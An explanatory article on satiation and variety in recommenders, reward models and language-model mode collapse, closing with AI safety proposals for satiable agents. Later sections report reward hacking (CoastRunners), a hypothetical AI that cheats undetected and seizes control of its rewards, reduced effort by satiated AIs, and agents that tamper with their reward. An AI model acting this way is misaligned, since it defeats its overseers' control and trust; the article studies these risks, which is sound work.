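In the same experiment, two standard algorithms that assume fixed tastes got total ratings of about 324, compared with 317 for rotation and 302 for blocks. These algorithms could favour the genres each reader liked, so over half an hour, learning which genre a reader likes may matter as much as avoiding repetition. The totals varied widely between readers, so the ranking is uncertain.

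### Learning how quickly people tire

Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, looked for satiation in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They measured a user's recent exposure to a genre by looking back over the last ten films and adding 1/k for each film of that genre watched k films ago. Three thrillers in a row give an exposure of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. If the user then watches three films of other genres, exposure to thrillers falls to 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.62.

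Average ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell as recent exposure rose. Ratings for drama rose at first and then fell, so a little repetition seemed to help. A fifth-degree polynomial explained 81% to 91% of the variation in these averages, though individual ratings varied much more. The data record when users submitted their ratings, which may not be when they watched the films.

The researchers then built simulators from real data and tested LinUCRL, an algorithm that learns the effect of recent exposure and plans ahead. In the film simulator, it averaged 3.54 after 2,000 recommendations, compared with 3.43 for an algorithm that learned the same effect but always chose the genre with the highest immediate rating.

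The gains were larger in a simulator based on 350 million records from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown the same users ads from two recommendation systems, A and B. Always using B gave 46% more clicks than always using A. LinUCRL learned to alternate between them and eventually got 76% more clicks than A, or 20% more than B. The best possible schedule got 95% more than A. An ordinary A/B test would have picked B and missed this gain. But nobody tried LinUCRL's schedule on live users, so the result depends on how well the simulator predicts users' responses to sequences that may be rare in the logs.

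Liu and colleagues, whose satiation model appeared in the first section, propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan for learning each item's satiation from scratch. Take the song with base value 1 that earns 1, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 when played repeatedly. Its shortfalls from the base value are 0, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and they follow the rule

next shortfall = 0.5 × current shortfall + 0.3.

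The slope is ρ, the share of satiation that carries over. The intercept is λρ, so dividing it by the slope gives the satiation penalty, λ = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. When ratings are noisy, the algorithm estimates the line by least squares, and its errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n plays.

The listener has to sit through a lot of repetition while the algorithm learns. With five songs and a planned run of 1,000 tracks, it starts by playing each song about 20 times in a row. Liu and colleagues prove that its total loss, compared with the best plan over a fixed number of steps ahead, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) log T for a run of T tracks, so the average loss per track approaches zero as the run gets longer. Their experiments were simulations with five items. Finding the best 30-step plan took 1,610 seconds, but planning in shorter blocks took less than two seconds and earned nearly as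 much reward.

An agent that knows about satiation but doesn't plan ahead can lose even more than the person in Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' fatigue model. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two items. The first is worth 1 after a rest and almost nothing when repeated, say 0.01. The second is always worth 0. An agent that takes the best immediate reward always picks the first item and earns 1.99 in 100 steps, while alternating between the two earns 50.

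Their model records how many steps in a row the agent has chosen each item or, if it has stopped, how long ago it stopped. An item's value falls during a streak but can follow any pattern during a break, so the model can represent a song that appeals only at certain intervals. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but repeating a well-chosen block of d steps comes within (K + 2)/d of the best average reward when there are K items with rewards between 0 and 1. For five items and a block of 70 steps, the loss is at most 0.1 per step.

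### Evidence from working products

*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) reports a trial with ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to elderly people. A bandit algorithm chose the suggestions for 34 users, subject to the company's limits on how often it could repeat each activity. Users accepted 61% of suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% under the company's usual rules. The usual rules also limited repetition, so the trial shows that learning preferences helped but doesn't isolate the benefit of the limits.

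Zvi and Kaminka also tested algorithms that learn a separate limit for each user and activity. In a simulator with 117 user profiles, the average number of accepted suggestions per session rose from 2.5 to 4.6 when users needed a minimum gap between repeats. The preferences came from ElliQ data, but the researchers drew most of the limits at random. The result therefore shows that the algorithm can find such limits if they exist. It needed 562 sessions on average, during which a real user would have to reject many suggestions.

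*Ephemeral State-Dependent Recommendation for Digital Content* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a large randomised experiment on an e-book platform. Overall, it worked best to recommend more of the same to readers who were currently focused on one genre and variety to those who were sampling several, with a reported 7.3% increase in annual revenue. For people with broader or more changeable tastes, it worked better to recommend variety when they were focused and more of the same when they were sampling. The best recommendation therefore depends on a reader's recent history, but it is not always variety.

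Large video platforms already seem to vary what they show. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. A user's top five topics took up about half of their viewing time on a given day, but about four of the five changed from one day to the next. Over six months, the top five took up only about a fifth of viewing time. Satiation could explain this rotation, but so could changes in the supply of videos.

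The researchers also hid a random 30% of the videos from 34 users during one of two sessions. Average engagement ratings fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7, although the users could scroll to as many videos as they wanted. One possible reason is that TikTok spaces out similar videos, and hiding videos at random brought them closer together.

YouTube engineers reduced the advantage that familiar content had in scores meant to predict user satisfaction. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that novel content gained a larger share of watch time, while total watch time stayed the same or rose slightly. However, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) describes limits that vary by user, beyond which more unfamiliar items bring no benefit or reduce engagement.

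### Loops around a repeatable reward

A trained agent can also exploit a reward that never runs out. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

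A simplified version shows why the agent keeps circling. Suppose a ten-step lap earns 3 points at the end, finishing the race takes 50 steps and earns 30, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling forever has a discounted return of 28, while heading for the finish has a return of 18. If each target gives points only once per race, a second lap earns nothing, and the best plan is to circle once and then finish.

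Satiation with recovery would not necessarily stop the agent from looping. The targets in CoastRunners already disappear when hit and then return, and the agent timed its laps to match. With a slower recovery, looping would earn less reward, but finishing the race would be better only if the recovery were slow enough. Here the reward needs a permanent record of which targets the boat has hit.

Even that record would not make the score a good measure of racing, since a boat could still hit every target once and finish last. Rewarding progress along the course would be closer to the designer's goal, but a poorly designed progress reward can also be exploited. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles. Potential-based shaping closes this loophole without any memory,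 because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Agents that repeatedly pick up a key in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, exploit a similar loophole.

### Variety mistaken for indifference

Designers sometimes infer a reward from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires an assumption about how behaviour reflects preferences. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but not always. In the one-state music world, the probability of choosing jazz is then

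P(jazz) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_J − r_F))),

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option.

Suppose a listener picks 20 tracks, strictly alternating between jazz and folk. The best fit is r_J = r_F, which means the listener is indifferent between the genres. If the designer assumes that one genre is better, they can explain the equal shares only by setting β to 0 and treating every choice as noise. The fit doesn't depend on the order of the tracks, so ten jazz tracks followed by ten folk tracks would lead to the same conclusion.

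The inference of indifference is partly correct. In Liu and colleagues' model, a listener should rotate songs that have equal base values and equal satiation, so a listener who does this may really like them equally. But it is a mistake to conclude that the listener would be just as happy with one song all evening.

The problem gets worse when the listener chooses some genres more often than others. A listener who repeats the pattern jazz, jazz, folk picks jazz two-thirds of the time. With β = 1, the inferred reward for jazz is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than for folk, and an agent that maximises this reward never plays folk.

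Including the last genre in the state captures much of what the simpler model misses. Suppose a listener switches genre 90% of the time, whichever genre came last. If each choice reflects only the value of the next track, the same formula with β = 1 gives switching a value ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than repeating. Fitting the model without memory to the same choices gives no preference.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. It studies the usual assumptions, including perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes are known to be wrong in most applications. The results are about wrong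 models of behaviour in general and don't measure the effect of satiation, but they suggest that ignoring even a small taste for variety could cause a large error.

### Comparisons that lose the order

Another way to learn a reward is to show people two recorded runs and ask which is better. In the standard method, a model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. If the totals for runs A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

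1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If the score of each track depends only on its genre, the playlists jazz–folk–jazz–folk and jazz–jazz–folk–folk always have the same total. The model then gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons it is trained on. The listener values the alternating playlist at 4 and the other at 2.8. With these totals, the same formula gives the alternating playlist a 77% chance. A similar loss of information occurs when people or models rate chatbot answers one at a time, which can reduce the variety of the text.

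Two history-aware methods drop the assumption that people judge each step separately. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains models on scores for whole runs. The models carry forward a summary of earlier steps and learn how much each step contributed to the total score. In one task, a treasure counts only if the agent has already collected a key. The models recovered the hidden rewards accurately enough to train successful agents, but the run scores came from known reward functions, not people.

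*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses human comparisons to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to score each step in light of the steps before it. The model also learns how much weight to give each step in the total. It solved complex control tasks from human preferences where earlier methods failed, and it gave more weight to critical events in a run.

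Neither paper tests satiation, but the same kind of model could learn that a second jazz track is worth less than the first. The recorded runs would have to span more than a single evening, though, because one evening can show how quickly a listener tires of jazz but not whether the appeal returns by next week.

### Errors that memory would not fix

An agent may serve too much of something because its reward leaves out history or because its reward measures the wrong thing. To tell which, a designer can ask whether taking the full history into account would make the reward right. It would for the music logs, given data that include repeats, but it would not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

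*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform, which ran a campaign of videos of celebrities telling users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these videos in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use rose by 2.18%. Its usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

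Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommendation algorithm, which had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the algorithm then recommended more of them. A record of each user's satiation would not have supplied data about videos the user had hardly seen. It also would not have changed the algorithm's objective, which rewarded engagement even when users would have been better off sleeping.

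Self-control creates a similar problem. Renjie Bao estimates that paying users of a short-drama app watch 82.1% more than they intended (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, 2026). Temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average and an episode lasts about one minute, so viewers are still tempted to watch another when an episode ends. A model with perfect memory would correctly predict that they will keep watching, but that isn't evidence that they are better off.

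In such cases, better memory can make things worse. LinUCRL got more clicks in the Criteo simulator because it learned when to switch before users lost interest. Switching in time helps users if clicks reflect what they want. On the drama app, the same timing could keep viewers watching even longer past the point where they meant to stop.

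## Why language models lose variety when each answer is scored alone

Chatbots have a version of the music agent's problem. When a user asks for a joke about coffee, any of hundreds of jokes would do, but many language models tell nearly the same one every time. Developers train these models partly with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model usually receives one question and one answer, so it can reward a joke for being funny but not for being different from the language model's other jokes.

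Suppose a model can tell only two jokes, A and B, and tells A with probability p. If each joke is scored alone, no mixture can have a higher expected score than both "always A" and "always B", as with the music agent's two genres. A mixture can score higher than both if jokes are scored in pairs. If two independently drawn jokes earn 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, the expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a model that always tells the same joke and 0.5 for an even mix.

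### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is often the model as it was before this stage of training. The new model π then maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is an answer, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

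where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. But small differences in reward can have large effects. With β = 0.1, a reward that is 0.3 higher multiplies an answer's odds by e³ ≈ 20, which turns an even split into 95% and 5%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the loss of diversity to optimising this objective correctly, not to a bug in the training algorithm.

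Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why equally good answers get different rewards. People tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model it by adding α ln π_ref(y) to the answer's true quality, so that text the reference model finds likely earns more. The best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, and α/β = 4, then the exponent is 5. Since 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 and 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010, the new shares are 88% and 12%.

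There is good evidence that the bias exists. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from a public dataset. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model (a model trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant) was used to measure typicality. In four preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although one of the four was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

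These estimates do not show that the bias is strong enough to cause the collapse. They use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 60–40 split shifts only to 61–39.

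### Where in training the variety disappears

Biased ratings may not be the main cause of the loss, since most of it can occur before a model starts learning from ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by open 70-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 family. They turned each poem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Imitation therefore accounts for about 71% of the total drop.

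Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern in three versions of Olmo 3, another open model. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
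| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version imitated reasoning from only two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from more sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which also scored answers one at a time. It kept almost all of its diversity, so scoring answers individually does not by itself explain the collapse. But RL-Zero had no reward for good creative writing, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Stories by the other two versions won more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

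Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one programming benchmark, but 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended questions, collecting 50 answers per question from each model. It compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models may add little variety. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

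In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question look alike even when they contain different ideas. Using the original answers, they found that 20% to 32% of same-question pairs with different ideas have a similarity above 0.8. The original paper reported 61% for all same-question pairs, using a sampling method intended to increase variety. The answers therefore do converge, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

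They also examined the paper's main example, metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues had described as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. There were also many rarer comparisons, and some answers offered several. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their description to two "visually prominent regions". It is unclear whether the river's dominance is a fault of the models, because people have used this metaphor since Heraclitus and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

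### Do trained models solve fewer kinds of problem?

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers measure the results by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Trained models do better on the first attempt, but base models often overtake them when both get many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute by reporting that the trained models used only reasoning paths already present in their base models and had lost some of those paths.

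For example, suppose a model tries either algebra or geometry on each problem without knowing which will work. Algebra solves 60% of the problems and geometry solves the other 40%.

| Chance of trying algebra | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 58% | 86% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

Liu (2026) proves a general version in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every shift between strategies that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting toward it doesn't lower the success rate on any problem. The theorem also assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not how well it works. This assumption is close to what the dispute is about, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute.

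Zhou and Li (2026) could check both parts in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* because they used a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a model can calculate 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

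Most of the loss occurred at the first operation. The trained model rarely chose some openings, and it completed solutions that began with them 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening. The model from step 50 completed them 11.3% of the time when given the opening. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. Mixing some of the earlier model's weights into the final model raised the number of solutions found by 37% without reducing pass@1.

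The narrowing may also come from training too long on problems the model can already sometimes solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed a model through 20 epochs of training. After the fifth epoch, pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, which already puts its pass@256 on that problem at almost 100%. More training on the problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

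*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base models' levels by adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of a model's ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the narrower view, finding that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's internal representations of errors. Standard RLVR often narrows the range of solutions, but the curriculum result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning can never widen it.

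### Scoring answers in groups

A direct remedy is to let an answer's reward depend on the other answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DARLING. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

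In their example, two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group average of 0.75, so it makes the repeated joke less likely and the other two more likely. If the reward were quality alone, all four would equal the average and the algorithm would learn nothing from them. Multiplying also keeps a bad joke from getting a high reward for being unusual. As with the submodular scores for whole runs, a repeat is worth less than a new item.

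The table compares DARLING with GRPO, a standard algorithm that used the same reward model without the diversity term. The win rate measures quality as judged by GPT-4o, and the last column counts answers with different meanings:

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
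| Llama 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved quality as well as diversity, possibly because the models explored more during training. In competition mathematics, it improved both pass@1 and pass@k. In one published example, the original 70B model was asked four times to name one place to buy a wallet and give no explanation, and it answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING, it named three different shops but, as a side effect, added a long justification to each answer.

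In pass@k training, a group of k attempts gets a reward of 1 if any of them is correct (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*). The same attempts can be used in many overlapping groups. For example, eight attempts form 70 groups of four. If two of the eight are correct, only 15 groups contain no correct answer, so the average reward is 55/70, or 0.79. Drawing overlapping groups cut the number of attempts needed from 128 to 32 with little loss in pass@k. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the method raised pass@k without reducing pass@1.

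In the algebra and geometry example, the best policy for pass@10 tries algebra 51% of the time, compared with 100% for pass@1. But pass@k training doesn't reward variety among correct answers to the same problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p = 1, even if the model gives the same solution every time. The method preserves alternatives when it's unclear which will work, but it wouldn't make coffee jokes more varied if every joke counts as correct.

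*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the average reward of a set of runs by the set's diversity and gives every run in the set the same training signal. Suppose diversity is the share of runs that are distinct. Four identical successes score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while three successes and a failure, all different, score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Reinforcing the failed run along with the others encourages exploration but can also reward mistakes. The experiments drew sets of four from eight runs at selected states. The method solved more configurations of small grid worlds than the methods it was compared with, and did better when allowed repeated attempts. However, it requires an environment that the program can reset to the selected states.

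Training can also preserve variety while scoring answers one at a time, if each reward depends on how common the answer is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. If two jokes both have a reward of 1 and the model tells one 88% of the time and the other 12%, the scaled rewards are 1.1 and 8.3. Training then favours the rarer joke until both are equally common. This is similar to the exploration method that rewards rarely visited states. In both, the reward has to change as the policy does.

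### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model by asking for several answers with their probabilities, a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. It kept Tulu 3's diversity at about 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for a direct request, so much of the missing variety was still in the model.

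Verbalized sampling may increase variety more by asking for several answers than by asking for their probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The gap between the plain list and verbalized sampling was larger for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. In one test with GPT-4o, 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling.

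Asking for a list helps because the first joke is in the model's context when it writes the second, and a reward model that scores the whole list can detect repeats. Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

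### Variety within one conversation

DARLING, pass@k training and polychromic objectives all compare a model's independent attempts. Variety within a conversation is a different property. Suppose a model always tells joke A first and joke B when the user asks for another. No user hears a repeat, but every user hears the same two jokes. A model that picks A or B at random each time varies its jokes across users, but it repeats itself half the time when a user asks for a second joke.

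As with the music agent, both the model and its reward need access to what came before. The model usually receives the earlier turns as input, but a reward model that receives only the latest request and answer gives a repeated answer the same score the fifth time as the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that use earlier turns. In one, the user repeatedly asks for another joke about coffee, and another combines such follow-ups with verbalized sampling. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, this combination found more of them than any other method. They also simulated conversations in which one speaker asks another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the second speaker's replies varied more within each conversation and came closer to human levels.

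These tests used prompting and did not train the models to avoid repeating themselves. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* studies a related failure, in which a single long text loses variety or starts to loop, and attributes it to the model's internal state becoming confined to a small region. Neither study tests recovery. Researchers could test it by having a model suggest a dinner every evening, giving it a record of the earlier dinners and varying how long ago they were.

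## Whether satiable needs make agents safer

A music agent has to keep track of a listener's satiation to serve that listener well. Some AI safety researchers are interested in agents that can themselves be satiated. Such an agent should gain less from drastic action than one whose reward can always go higher.

### The argument from bounded needs

Discussions of AI risk often feature the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that values only paperclips and turns everything within reach into more of them. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta contrast such maximisers with living things, which have homeostatic needs. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI systems should have several such needs. If an agent with these needs overshoots a target, it has failed at that goal, even if its other goals are unaffected.

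Putting an upper bound on reward changes which gambles are worth taking. Suppose an agent can either make 100 paperclips for certain or try to take over a steelworks, with a 1% chance of making a million paperclips and a 99% chance of making none. If every paperclip is worth 1, the gamble has an expected value of 10,000 and the safe plan has a value of 100. If the agent needs only 100 paperclips and extra ones are worth nothing, the gamble's expected value falls to 1, while the safe plan is still worth 100.

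Having several needs adds a second restraint. As with hunger and thirst, meeting the most pressing need usually brings the largest reward, so the agent has a reason to switch goals before it takes any one of them to extremes.

For goals without a natural target, such as making money, Pihlakas and colleagues recommend diminishing returns, which also favour balance. They describe eight grid worlds that Pihlakas designed to expose typical failures, such as overshooting a bounded need or using up a shared resource.

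### Satisfying wants that nobody intended

Pihlakas proposes that designers choose satiable goals from the start. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers goals that an AI might acquire by accident in training, such as getting high scores from whatever program grades its work. Redwood proposes that developers satisfy such goals when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

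The proposal compares these wants to hunger. A hungry person can still be good, but almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when food has spilled nearby. Redwood Research thinks an AI doing safety research that humans cannot check is in the same position as the unwatched dog.

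The essay applies the idea to a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI named Alex seeks reward. Developers penalise the cheating they notice, so Alex learns to cheat without getting caught, and eventually it seizes control of its own rewards. If Alex instead received nearly the full reward for every task where it was not caught cheating, it would have little left to gain.

To find out how much to pay, developers would proceed as follows:

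1. Choose a task similar to those the AI will do in practice.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for when the AI gets caught, such as the average reward from recent training.
3. Choose a satiation fraction, such as 0.99.
4. Let the AI choose between a guaranteed payment S and a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. Adjust S until the AI is indifferent.
5. Pay S for every task in real use, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

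Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the AI and the best cheap outcome 1. S is then worth 0.99, so seizing control would gain the AI only 0.01 even if success were certain. If the AI believes with probability q that the developers will keep their promise, it should try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 0.99q. This threshold is 99% when q = 1 but 59% when q = 0.6. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to keep their promises even in experiments.

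A satiated AI may also try less hard, because even a slight competing preference can outweigh the little reward left to gain. In theory, an AI that cares only about its score should work as hard for the last 0.01 as for a full score of 1. But suppose it also values finishing early at 0.005, and extra work would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. The extra work is worth 0.1 if the full score depends on success, but only 0.001 if just the last 0.01 does, so the satiated AI stops. Redwood Research suggests that further training could restore the effort, but warns that it could also make the reward less satisfying.

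The other main worry is that an AI whose modest wishes are satisfied may act on more ambitious ones. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first could leave it acting mainly on the second. Its wish to avoid losing its reward would still restrain it somewhat. Redwood Research considers the proposal most promising for AIs that largely want to help and cannot yet overpower their developers. It does not expect satiation to control an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

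It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In a small trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read a draft of the proposal and was then asked to choose between a charity donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it took the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. Its one choice reveals little, because a wording mistake made the donation never worse than the alternative.

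Redwood Research's later *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing a suitable want in advance. Training with a flawed reward sometimes reinforces cheating and the motive behind it. Developers would try to make that motive relatively harmless, such as a wish for a high score, and then satisfy it when the AI is in use. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports that in the first experiments this did not work without a warm start, meaning preliminary training. Without one, the model cheated as much in testing as in training.

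### An agent that can reset its own needs

Under Redwood Research's proposal, the developers control the payment. Metoyer tested what happens when a satiable agent can supply its own. The agent has the three growing needs described in the section on homeostasis, and it can earn at most 0.75 per episode by relieving them. One is the need to explore. Picking up an object completely satisfies the second, and opening a door satisfies the third.

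The experiments used two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to get a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Succeeding at step t out of T earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so a quick success earns almost 1. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area. One of its seven actions, "done", normally does nothing, but in the tampering experiments it reset all three needs to zero. Using it is reward tampering because the agent changes an input to its reward without exploring, finding a key or opening a door.

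The agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Some of them also used advantage normalisation, which rescales these comparisons within each batch of experience. The table shows how many of 20 training runs ended with the agent solving at least 90% of its episodes:

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | With reset | Without reset |
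|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents with the reset therefore succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

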